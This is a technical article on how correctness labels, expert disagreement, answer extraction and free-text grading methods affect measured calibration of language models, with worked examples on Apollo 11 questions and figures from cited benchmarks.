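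An answer can be true but incomplete. "Neil Armstrong" is an incomplete answer to "Who walked on the Moon during Apollo 11?" because it omits Aldrin. But "Why did the Apollo programme end?" has no fixed list of reasons, so the scoring standard has to specify how many are enough. *LongRecall* (2025) found disputes over this threshold in questions on expert topics. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, told physicians to accept answers that were accurate, "sufficiently complete" and free of false statements, which left each physician to decide what was sufficient.

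Their rule does settle how to score a correct answer that comes with a false aside, such as "July 1969, when Armstrong, Aldrin and Collins walked on the Moon". The answer is wrong under this rule because Michael Collins stayed in orbit, but it is right under a rule that requires only the correct date. Lasik and colleagues found fourteen answers with defects in unnecessary content. The experts had rejected all fourteen, while the model graders had accepted them.

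Finally, an answer may contain a claim that nobody can check, such as the second sentence of "July 1969. Armstrong was more nervous than Aldrin during the descent." That claim may be true, but a grader who can only mark answers correct or incorrect has to guess. Philipp and colleagues let physicians abstain, but only when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, which does not cover claims that no expert could check.

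### Three notions of correctness

Many of these disputes are about how to score a partly correct answer. An all-or-nothing label gives it no credit, while a graded score can give it some, such as four points out of five. A third method is to measure the share of claims that are true, which requires splitting the answer into single statements and checking each one.

"80% confident" means something different in each case. With all-or-nothing labels, it means that eight in ten such answers are right. With a share of true claims, it means that on average 80% of the statements in such answers are true. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, each with a probability of 0.8 of being true, and errors occur independently. The expected share of true claims is 0.8, but the probability that the whole answer is right is only

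$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

If the claims are always either all correct or all wrong, the probability that the whole answer is correct is 0.8. A score calibrated for single claims therefore can't simply serve as confidence in the whole answer.

When an answer can be partly correct, saying that a model is "80% confident" in it is ambiguous. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, point out that this can mean 80% confidence that the answer is completely right, or complete confidence that the answer is 80% right. The first reading ignores partial credit and the second leaves no room for uncertainty about the score, so they propose statements of the form "I am x% confident that this answer is y% correct".

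### Correctness and confidence as distributions

Huang and colleagues replace both the correctness label and the confidence score with distributions over a set of scores $s$. In most of their experiments, the scores are the grades 0 to 5 divided by five. For each answer, $P_T(s)$ is the probability that it deserves the score $s$, and $P_C(s)$ is the model's confidence that it does. The label is a distribution because graders may weigh accuracy, clarity and completeness differently.

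For two of the datasets, the estimate of $P_T$ comes from having GPT-4 grade each answer three times. Two methods estimate the model's confidence. In self-evaluation, the model grades its own answer ten times without seeing the reference answer, and $P_C(s)$ is the share of runs that give the score $s$. In self-consistency, the model writes ten answers to the same question, and a program or another model scores how similar the first is to each of the others. Depending on the task, the comparison covers the whole text, its sentences, its factual claims or the names in it.

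For example, suppose a model grades its answer 5 once, 4 five times, 3 three times and 2 once. Its expected score is

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.72$$

If GPT-4 grades the answer 4, 4 and 3, the expected correctness is 0.73, which is almost the same.

Huang and colleagues compare the distributions with three metrics. ECE-M extends the expected calibration error to several levels of correctness. Among the answers to which a model assigns a 50% chance of scoring 0.8, half should score 0.8. The metric computes the calibration error separately for each level and weights it by how often that level occurs:

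$$\text{ECE-M} = \sum_{s} \Pr(T = s)\; \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\Pr(T = s \mid P_C(s)) - P_C(s)\bigr|$$

Here $T$ is the answer's correctness score. ECE-M treats a near miss like a complete miss, so the correlation between expected confidence and expected correctness is also reported.

The last metric, selective F1, measures how well the model picks out good answers. It combines the share of selected answers that are good with the share of good answers that the model selects. It uses one threshold for correctness and another for confidence. In the example, the model gives a probability of 0.6 that the answer scores at least 0.8. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the model would select the answer. This counts as an error because the answer's expected correctness of 0.73 is below 0.8.

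ECE-M can look respectable for useless scores. One baseline, which used the probability of the text, put nearly all confidence on a score of 0. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, its ECE-M was 0.28 and its correlation was 0.01. The formula explains why. If the true scores were spread evenly over six levels, a model that always predicted 0 would get

$$\tfrac{1}{6} \times \tfrac{5}{6} + 5 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^2 \approx 0.28$$

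On news summaries, where most true scores were close to 0.8, the same baseline had an ECE-M of 0.77.

On average across five models, self-consistency worked best on ASQA, with an ECE-M of 0.18 and a correlation of 0.47, against 0.29 and 0.16 for self-evaluation. On the summaries, self-evaluation did better, with an ECE-M of 0.15 against 0.65 for self-consistency. Huang and colleagues suggest that agreement between answers is easier to measure when the answers consist of facts. GPT-3.5 wrote the best answers on ASQA and had the highest selective F1, although its ECE-M and correlation were the worst of the five. Selective F1 therefore partly measures how good a model's answers are.

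The framework doesn't depend on the models, which are old now. Its weak point is the target distribution. Three grades from GPT-4 measure how much one grader varies between runs, which may have little to do with how much qualified people disagree. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that both people and GPT-4 will struggle to capture this distribution on subjective tasks.

### One answer, three labels

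Suppose someone asks how the first Moon landing happened and why Armstrong took over the steering. A model gives this 150-word answer, with a confidence of 0.8:

> Apollo 11 lifted off from Florida on 16 July 1969. Neil Armstrong commanded the mission. Four days after launch, he and Buzz Aldrin began their descent in the lunar module, a small spacecraft named Eagle. Michael Collins stayed in lunar orbit aboard the command module, Columbia. During the descent, Eagle's guidance computer repeatedly raised alarms because it had too much work to do. Engineers in Houston judged that the crew could safely continue. Near the surface, Armstrong took manual control and flew the module to its landing site. Eagle landed in the Sea of Tranquillity on 20 July with little fuel to spare. Armstrong stepped onto the surface more than six hours later, and Aldrin followed about twenty minutes after him. The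 two men spent about five hours outside collecting rocks and soil, setting up scientific experiments and taking photographs before climbing back into the module.

The last sentence is false, because the astronauts spent only about two and a half hours outside. The answer also omits why Armstrong took over. He did so because the automatic system was steering towards a crater surrounded by boulders.

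| Notion | How the answer fares | Label | Confidence of 0.8 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | One false statement, and half of the question unanswered | 0 | 0.8 too high |
| Degree | 3 out of 5: on topic and mostly accurate, with an omission | 0.6 | 0.2 too high |
| Share of true claims | 9 of 10, counting each sentence as one claim | 0.9 | 0.1 too low |

The grade of 3 follows the scale that Huang and colleagues used for ASQA, though a lenient grader might give a 4. The share of true claims is the highest label because the missing explanation doesn't lower it. If every answer in a test were like this one, the same confidence scores would look badly overconfident under one notion of correctness and slightly underconfident under another.

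### How often experts disagree

Choosing a notion of correctness doesn't guarantee that qualified people will apply it in the same way. HealthBench is a large medical dataset in which physicians judge whether a model's response meets one criterion at a time. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Nearly all cases had exactly two physicians. Since they judged 77% of the criteria as met, two people guessing at that rate would already agree about 65% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is roughly

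$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.775 - 0.646}{1 - 0.646} \approx 0.36$$

Philipp and colleagues used flashcard questions, which had much shorter answers, and found a mean kappa of 0.61 between pairs of physicians. Agreement also depends on the task. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), agreement ranged from 67% on one set of diagnostic cases to 95% on questions about managing patients. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found the least agreement on how well a response applied medical evidence, with kappas of 0.48 to 0.69 for individual physicians.

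Lawyers disagree at least as much when they grade answers. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts graded 50 answers from 0 to 10, and their grades differed by 1.95 points on average. In *LegalScope* (2026), two practising lawyers scored answers about real cases. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large differences more than small ones, was 0.56 to 0.68. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 graders marked each script. The highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average, on an 18-point scale. The graders had a sample solution but no scheme for awarding points.

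In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts rank three long research reports on the same question. The experts agreed only 55% of the time, while similar benchmarks report 68% to 84%. These figures measure overall preference, so they are weaker evidence about correctness than the medical and legal figures.

### Noise, or no single right label?

If graders simply make random errors, averaging should remove them. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58, and that of the average of all 17 was 0.96. The standard formula for averaging $k$ graders with independent errors predicts exactly this:

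$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1} = \frac{17 \times 0.58}{1 + 16 \times 0.58} \approx 0.96$$

By the same formula, three professors would reach 0.81. However, a stable average does not prove that the differences between the professors were errors, because lasting and reasonable differences of opinion would have produced a stable average too.

Studies of clearer questions and standards give better evidence that some disagreement is avoidable. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers agreed strongly when they had a list of the legal issues to check. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was unclear, and in 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. The rate was barely higher, at 13.4%, where the medicine itself was uncertain but the question was clear. Still, these categories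 explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues argue that some disagreements between graders have no right resolution. Three examiners graded 15 answers to three Thai bar exam questions. On two of the questions, they agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). On the third, three answers reached the right conclusion but left out the legal provision that decides the case, and the grading rules don't specify how serious that omission is. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 points, and the other two gave them 6 to 8, which brought the overall alpha down to 0.36. The sample is tiny, but random error is a hard explanation to support because the same examiner was strict on all three answers.

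Averaging can produce a grade that no examiner supports. One of the disputed answers got 1, 7 and 8, which average 5.3. On the exam's scale, that means "acceptable" reasoning, but one examiner had judged the reasoning unusable and the other two had judged it good. Adding model graders doesn't add support for the strict judgment either, since 22 of 26 models graded the disputed answers roughly as the lenient majority did and none matched the strict examiner.

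Under German examination law, a question can have more than one right answer. Nagl explains that examiners may not mark a defensible and well-argued solution as wrong, even if it differs from the model solution. In *GrowLoop* (2026), experts rated conversational responses and were unanimous on only about half of them. The paper concludes that no single truth exists for the rest. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) likewise treats disagreement between experts as something to study, not as an error in the data. But both papers deal with more subjective judgments than whether a medical or legal answer is correct.

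A split vote among raters doesn't show why they disagree. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates real differences in interpretation from careless errors and from the effect of forcing raters to choose one label. A vote can be 6 to 4 because six raters are sure that an answer is right and four are sure that it is wrong, or because all ten consider both labels reasonable and pick one only because they must. The paper therefore suggests letting raters mark every label they find reasonable.

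Another way to separate noise from different standards is to have graders score the same answer twice. Graders who contradict themselves are adding noise, while disagreements between graders that persist point to different standards. Borgohain and Mariathas could not check this, because no physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice. They cite a study in which pathologists re-examining borderline biopsies agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time, so noise may account for a good part of the disagreement in medicine.

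Measured calibration depends on how testers handle disagreement about whether an answer is correct. Suppose a model always states a confidence of 0.8 and, for each answer, 80% of qualified physicians would accept it. If testers use the majority vote of a large panel, they will mark every answer right, and the model will look underconfident by 20 percentage points. If they instead ask one randomly chosen physician about each answer, they will mark about 80% of the answers right, and the model will look well calibrated.

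## Extracting an answer from a long response

Grading a long response requires first finding the short answer it gives, a step called answer extraction. Suppose a model works through an arithmetic problem for 300 words, gets 42, revises this to 45 after finding a mistake, and ends with "so each child receives 45 apples, or 15 per day". A reader can see that the answer is 45, but a program that takes the last number extracts 15 and marks the response wrong. This is an extraction error whether or not 45 is correct, which the grader has to check separately.

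### Ways to find the answer

The simplest method is to tell the model how to end its response. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) told 36 open-weight models to finish with "Final answer:" followed by their answer, and a program extracted whatever came after those words. In mathematics, testers often ask the model instead to put its result in a typesetting command that draws a box around it.

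Models don't always follow the requested answer format, so most extraction programs have fallback patterns. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) built a program that looks for a boxed answer, then for phrases such as "The answer is", then for code blocks and formatted text, and finally applies rules specific to the task. They developed it on more than 5,000 responses and report a success rate of 98.7%. Their tasks were basic ones, such as sorting and addition, where it is fairly clear what an answer looks like.

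Loose patterns find more answers, but also more false ones. A pattern that accepts any letter after "answer" and a space would extract "i" from "the answer is B". *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025), a study of medical exams, uses a deliberately strict extractor that returns an error if a response contains conflicting answers. This reduces false answers but leaves more responses without an extracted answer.

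Constraining the output removes the need to search a long response for the answer. Software can block every token except the permitted ones, as Müller and colleagues did with the answer letters, or the prompt can restrict the model to giving only the answer. But the model then can't reason before answering. With such a strict prompt, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' models averaged 43.1% on GSM8K, compared with 73.6% when they could reason first. The gap was much smaller on MMLU, where they averaged 59.4% and 62.0%. The constraint therefore changes which answers the models give, and calibration measured under it may not hold when the same models reason freely.

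A language model can also extract the answer. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), GPT-4o mini reads each question and response and returns a letter, with pattern matching only as a backup. How well this works depends on the model. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways of identifying the option chosen in responses to an opinion survey. String matching was right 55% of the time. The small model Mistral 7B was right 35% of the time without examples, 72% with four examples and 99% after training on about a thousand labelled responses.

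*Noise or Nuance* (2025) compared pattern matching with a language model for extracting answers in a task that involved filling gaps in a knowledge base. About 27% of the answers extracted by pattern matching were correct, compared with 9% for the language model, and pattern matching also found slightly more of the correct answers. The paper suggests that the language model may have added poor answers of its own instead of just handling unusual formats.

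Finally, a tester can ask the original model to restate its answer. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the model its own reasoning again, followed by "Answer:", and take the most probable option. This requires an extra call, and the restated answer sometimes differs from the one in the original response.

### How often extraction fails

The table shows the percentage of responses in which Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' program found no final answer. MATH is a collection of competition problems.

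| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 21.8 | 47.4 | 32.4 | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.9 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 25.4 | 92.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.1 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.1 | 4.3 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 1.6 | 17.4 | 51.1 | 1.3 | 15.8 |

Failure rates vary with both the model and the test. Larger models usually follow the format better, but Llama 3 70B failed to follow it on MATH far more often than the 3B version did.

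The share of unreadable responses that were correct also varies. To measure it, the researchers had a separate language model judge every response in full. The judge agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of a sample. On MATH, 92.1% of Llama 3 70B's responses were unreadable, and parsing failures lowered its accuracy by 71.5 percentage points, so 71.5/92.1, or 78%, of the unreadable responses were right. The model had solved most of the problems but hadn't ended its responses with the required phrase. For Llama 3 3B on GPQA, the same calculation gives 5.8/32.4, or 18%, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Many of those responses may have contained no answer, since the researchers cut every response off at 2,048 tokens.

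Finding the phrase does not guarantee a usable answer either. Qwen3 32B almost always produced it on MMLU, yet its measured accuracy was 27.9 points too low because the text after the phrase often didn't match the bare letter in the answer key. In a maths example from the paper, the response gave the correct result, 45, but the typesetting commands around it made the comparison fail. On multiple-choice tests, Qwen3 32B fell by an average of almost 18 places in the ranking of 36 models.

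Using a more accurate grader only when the pattern finds no answer therefore misses most of the errors. When the researchers did this with a small grading model they had trained, the share of correct labels on multiple-choice tests rose from 88.8% to only 90.5%. The share was 97.7% when they used the grading model on every response.

The technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compares pattern matching with a human reader, who checked 100 responses per model and test. On MMLU, Gemma 3 27B scored 80% and Qwen3 32B scored 79% under pattern matching, but the human reader scored them at 80% and 85%. Gemma's one-point lead on 100 questions is a single answer, so the change in ranking matters less than the six points Qwen lost under pattern matching. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B lost 35 points, with 57% under pattern matching and 92% according to the human reader.

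Rankings also changed when Jo and colleagues applied five extraction rules to the same MMLU responses from reasoning models. Under the strictest rule, Qwen3 8B scored higher than the 14B and 32B models. A more flexible version of that rule put the 14B model first. Restating the answer put the 32B model first with 87.1%, compared with 82.1% under the extraction rule that gave it its highest score. Jo and colleagues take the return to a ranking by size as a sign that restating works. This is weak evidence, because Srivastava and colleagues found the 14B model ahead of the 32B one on basic arithmetic. Stronger evidence comes from a manual check of 300 cases where the two methods disagreed, in which the restated answer matched a human reading of the reasoning far more often than the extracted one did.

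Between 2.8% and 6.8% of the responses in that study never finished reasoning, mostly because the model repeated itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. For Qwen3 14B, the best rule found no answer in 44% of these unfinished responses. For Qwen3 8B, the best rule took the last single capital letter in the text as the answer. It found an answer in 96% of the unfinished responses, but more than half of those answers were wrong. Some of the letters may have been options the model was still discussing when it reached the limit.

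### Numbers in other languages

MGSM consists of 250 school maths problems in English and ten other languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English but only 80.0% in French with a widely available scoring script. The script deletes commas, treats a dot as a decimal point and drops trailing zeros after it. French responses may use a dot to separate thousands, so the script turns "2.000", meaning two thousand, into 2.

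A better extraction rule alone raised GPT-5's French score to 90.0%, and also correcting faulty questions raised it to 98.4%. Gemma 3 27B often wrote its Bengali answers in Bengali numerals, which the script could not match with the reference answers. Converting the numerals raised its score from 45.2% to 86.4%. Measuring calibration with the original script would have made Gemma look badly overconfident in Bengali, but much of that apparent overconfidence would have come from the unmatched numerals.

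### When the first token and the text disagree

On multiple-choice questions, many testers ignore the text of the reply and take the letter with the highest probability at its first position. If the model begins with "Sure" and then explains its choice, it may choose a different option in the text.

Wang and colleagues measured how often the first-token answer differed from the text answer in six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. When the models were told to give only a single letter on MMLU, the two answers differed on 9.0% of questions for Mixtral 8x7B and 51.4% for Llama 2 7B. Some of the mismatches were refusals: Llama 2 7B refused every question in the subject "moral scenarios", but the first-token method still recorded a letter for each. Llama 2 7B's accuracy was 41.0% by its text and 34.9% by its first token. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that text answers generally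 scored higher on MMLU.

Accuracy can hide the problem, however. The two methods extracted different choices for one question in eleven, but Mixtral scored 66.3% by one and 65.9% by the other because the gains and losses almost cancelled out. They may not cancel out in a calibration test, which pairs each confidence score with a correctness label. Suppose the first-token probabilities favour C at 0.7, but the text concludes that the answer is A, which is correct. A tester who takes the confidence from the first token and the label from the text records a correct answer at 0.7 confidence, even though the first-token probability of A was at most 0.3.

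These models are old, and the newer instruction-tuned ones that Müller and colleagues tested rarely answered with anything other than the answer letters. The mismatch rates from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to current models, but it is still easy to compare the two readings on a sample of responses.

### What unreadable answers do to calibration

Take a model that always states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. Suppose the program can't read 10% of its responses, and these are as likely to be right as the others. If the tester marks them wrong, measured accuracy is

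$$0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.72$$

The model now appears overconfident by 8 percentage points, although its confidence was perfectly calibrated.

Dropping the unreadable responses from the test would solve the problem here, because the remaining 90% are still right 80% of the time. But long and confused responses may be harder to read, and they may also come from harder questions. Suppose only 40% of the unreadable responses are right. With overall accuracy $a$, unreadable share $u$ and accuracy $a_u$ among the unreadable responses, the two treatments give

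$$\text{marked wrong: } a - u\,a_u = 0.76, \qquad \text{dropped: } \frac{a - u\,a_u}{1-u} = \frac{0.76}{0.90} \approx 0.844$$

The model looks overconfident by 4 points under the first treatment and underconfident by 4.4 points under the second.

A third treatment is to pick an option at random, as *ABCD* (2026) does when a model gives no answer. With four options, a quarter of these picks are right.

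| Treatment of the unreadable 10% | Accuracy if 80% of them are right | Accuracy if 40% of them are right |
|---|---|---|
| Read correctly | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Marked wrong | 72.0% | 76.0% |
| Dropped | 80.0% | 84.4% |
| Replaced by a random option | 74.5% | 78.5% |

The random option comes closest in the last column only because its 25% is nearer to 40% than zero is. It also attaches the model's confidence to an answer the model never gave. The treatment of failed extractions hardly matters for most models in *ABCD*, because the main rules could extract an answer from about 98% of their outputs. With a failure rate like Llama 3 3B's 47% on MMLU-Pro, it could determine the result.

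Marking unreadable responses wrong is reasonable if the test is meant to measure how well a model works inside a program that needs a fixed format. The 72% is then the true success rate, and the stated 80% is too high. But this scoring gives little information about how well the model's stated confidence tracks whether its answers are right. If a study reports the number of unreadable responses, and the results with and without them, readers can see how much the results depend on this choice.

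### One mistake, two effects

Uncertainty methods that sample many responses and compare their final answers use extraction twice. The program groups the responses by their extracted answers to compute the confidence score, and the grader checks one of those answers to assign the correctness label.

Suppose the right answer to a French maths problem is two thousand. Of ten sampled responses, three end with "2.000", three with "2000" and four with "1800". Six of the ten agree on two thousand, so the most common answer is labelled correct and has a confidence of 0.6. The faulty MGSM script reads "2.000" as 2, which splits those six into three answers of 2 and three of 2000. The most common answer is then 1800, which is labelled wrong and has a confidence of 0.4.

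If all ten responses end with "2.000", the script reads each one as 2. The confidence stays at 1.0, but the label changes from right to wrong, so the test records a completely confident error. Sampling more responses won't reveal the mistake, because the script will misread them in the same way.

The tester must also decide whether to count responses from which no answer can be read. If five responses give B, one gives C and four are unreadable, the confidence in B is 0.5 when the tester counts all ten and 0.83 when the tester counts only the six readable ones. If the four unreadable responses also said B, the confidence should have been 0.9.

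### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions released in 2025, uses a language model to extract and grade each answer in a single call. The prompt asks the tested model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The grading model then receives the question, the whole response and the reference answer. It writes down the final answer it finds, or "None" if it finds none, decides whether this matches the reference answer, and copies out the stated confidence. Because it records the extracted answer separately, a person can check whether a disputed grade comes from misreading the response or from misjudging the answer.

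The confidence score can go missing too. If a response doesn't state one, the grading instructions say to record 100%. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time and states 20% confidence, but leaves out the percentage in 5% of its responses, which are also right 20% of the time. Those responses now have a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0.2, so the expected calibration error rises from zero to

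$$0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.04$$

The benchmark reports the root mean square of the gaps, which weights large gaps more heavily. By that measure, the same omissions produce an error of

$$\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.8^2} \approx 0.18$$

even though every percentage the model did state was perfectly calibrated.

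## How free-text answers are graded

For the question "In which month and year did people first land on the Moon?", the reference answer might be "July 1969". A model might reply, "The first people landed on the Moon in July 1969, during the Apollo 11 mission." The reply is correct, but it has thirteen words beyond the two in the reference answer. Whether it passes depends on how the grader treats those extra words.

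### Matching words

Exact match accepts a response only if it is identical to the reference answer, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation, so it rejects the fifteen-word reply. Containment, a looser rule, accepts any response that includes the reference answer. It accepts the fifteen-word reply, but it would also accept "Not July 1969 but July 1970".

In a pilot study on trivia questions, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* found that exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. Containment rejected 19 of the correct answers but accepted two of the wrong ones.

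Word-overlap metrics give partial credit. ROUGE-L, a metric from research on summarization, looks for the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. For the Moon reply, that sequence is "July 1969", which has two words. Precision is its share of the response, recall is its share of the reference answer, and F1 combines the two:

$$P = \frac{2}{15} \approx 0.13, \qquad R = \frac{2}{2} = 1, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} \approx 0.24$$

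Each response has to be labeled right or wrong, so the tester needs a threshold above which a response counts as right. Other responses to the same question show how hard it is to choose that threshold.

| Response | Correct? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "July 1969" | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The fifteen-word reply | yes | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| "In the seventh month of 1969" | yes | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
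| "July 1968" | no | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "Not July 1969 but July 1970" | no | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

At a threshold of 0.5, both wrong answers pass and two right ones fail. At 0.2 every answer passes, and at 0.6 only the exact copy does. Scoring by recall alone would let the fifteen-word reply pass, but it would give the last answer a perfect score too.

The penalty for wordiness follows directly from the formula. If a response of $n$ words contains the whole reference answer of $r$ words, then

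$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{n + r}, \qquad \text{so} \quad F_1 \ge 0.5 \;\text{ only if }\; n \le 3r$$

A two-word reference answer therefore allows a response of at most six words. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used ROUGE-L for four tests in which models answer questions about a given passage. Gemma 3 27B followed the required format almost every time, yet its measured accuracy was 28.7 percentage points too low. Wordy answers often caused such underestimates.

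### Comparing meanings

Embedding similarity tries to get past the wording. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors for the response and the reference answer:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Comparing vectors can show that "in the seventh month of 1969" is close to "July 1969". But "July 1968" is also close, and probably closer than the fifteen-word reply, whose vector also reflects the landing and the Apollo mission. Grading still requires a threshold, and two different answers can be close in meaning.

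Other metrics use a small neural network that takes both texts and predicts a score. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested one of these, BLEURT, with a default threshold of 0.5. On the school science test ARC-Easy, it labeled only 15.1% of responses correctly, and a larger version of BLEURT got the same result. A grader that rejected everything would also get this result if the models had answered about 85% of the questions correctly. The figure therefore reflects the threshold more than BLEURT's ability to tell better answers from worse ones.

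### Asking a language model

In answer matching, a language model compares the response directly with the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues tell the grading model that a response matches if it contains at least as much information as the reference answer, so "Labrador" matches the reference "dog". The model must judge only whether the response matches, not whether it is true, and output 1 or 0. Under these instructions, the fifteen-word reply passes and "1969" fails because the month is missing.

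The instructions also allow numerical answers a relative error of less than 1%. This tolerance makes sense for a measured quantity, but a model that applied it to years would accept 1950 when the correct answer is 1969.

Without a reference answer, the grading model receives only the question and the response. Chandak and colleagues prompt it to judge, to the best of its knowledge, whether the response is correct and complete. The Moon question is easy enough that almost any current model would accept the reply. But on an obscure question, the grader must work out the answer itself, and it may make the same mistake as the model it is grading.

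A small model can match answers well if it is trained on labelled examples. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 0.6B labelled 50.2% of MMLU responses correctly before this training and 94.3% after it. JudgeLM, a grading model with 33 billion parameters that scores responses from 1 to 10, reached 66.6%.

### Testing the graders

Chandak and colleagues compared these methods on the hardest problems in MATH, where a rule-based program can check the answers. They had Qwen2.5 7B answer the problems in free text and used the program's grades as the ground truth. They also gave the model the same problems as multiple-choice questions and checked whether it got each problem right in both formats.

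They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = m^2 + (1-m)^2$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $m$ is the average of two shares: the share of responses the grader marks right and the share that are actually right. If 70% of the responses are right, a grader that accepts everything is correct 70% of the time. In this case $m$ is 0.85 and the chance agreement $P_e$ is 0.745, so pi is −0.18. Kappa, which estimates chance agreement from the two shares separately instead of their average, would be 0. Chandak and colleagues prefer pi because, at the same observed agreement, kappa rises when the share the grader marks right moves away from the true share.

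| Method | Scott's pi on MATH |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Tested model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Option with the highest probability as a continuation of the question | 0.07 |

A model with 1.7 billion parameters that was given the reference answer did far better than a model almost four hundred times its size that wasn't. The low result for multiple choice came mostly from problems that the model got right with options and wrong in free text, which made up 85% of the disagreements.

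Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, almost the same as the 52% from answer matching, but its pi was only 0.43. It marked about the right number of problems as solved but was often wrong about which ones. These errors may cancel out when measuring accuracy, but they don't necessarily cancel out in a calibration test.

MATH is an easy case for answer matching because a program can check the answers. Chandak and colleagues therefore also had people grade free-text answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the most carefully checked part of GPQA. Two of the researchers graded about 800 responses per dataset from four models, and could use web search and calculators. They spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro response and about five minutes on each GPQA-Diamond question, which had four responses.

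The researchers then dropped the questions that depended on their options or had several right answers, which left 126 of 198 from GPQA-Diamond and 493 of 800 from MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro sample had already passed a filter, because DeepSeek v3 had reduced about 12,000 questions to 5,500 that seemed answerable without options. Together, the two filters would leave roughly

$$\frac{5500}{12000} \times \frac{493}{800} \approx 28\%$$

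of MMLU-Pro. The results apply only to the kind of question that survived.

When matching answers to a reference on these questions, small Qwen3 models agreed with a human grader almost as well as the two human graders agreed with each other. Larger models doing the same task were within the range of human disagreement. Frontier models grading without the reference answer did worse, and in over 80% of their errors they accepted a wrong answer. Grading with that bias makes the tested model look more accurate, and so less overconfident, than it is.

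The questions covered so many specialist fields that the two researchers could not check the facts independently. They could only compare responses with the reference answers, as the matching models did, so an error in a reference answer would have skewed both the human and the model grades.

Uncertainty researchers graded answers this way before these tests. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, removed the options from MMLU and had a strong language model compare each answer with the correct option. They checked this against human grading and used the resulting labels to test confidence scores. The choice of grader matters more for older studies, since Chandak and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, matched answers poorly.

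### Where answer matching fails

Even a capable matching model will reject right answers that are missing from the reference list. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* measured this on 384 of the EVOUNA answers that its annotators had checked against sources. The table gives each grader's average score for wrong answers and how far its average score for right answers fell below 1. Zero is ideal in both columns. BEM and PEDANTS are small models trained to recognize equivalent answers.

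| Grader | Credit for wrong answers | Credit missing from right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Containment | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| BEM | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| PEDANTS | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Language model with reference list, right or wrong | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Language model with reference list and retrieved facts | 0.07 | 0.08 |

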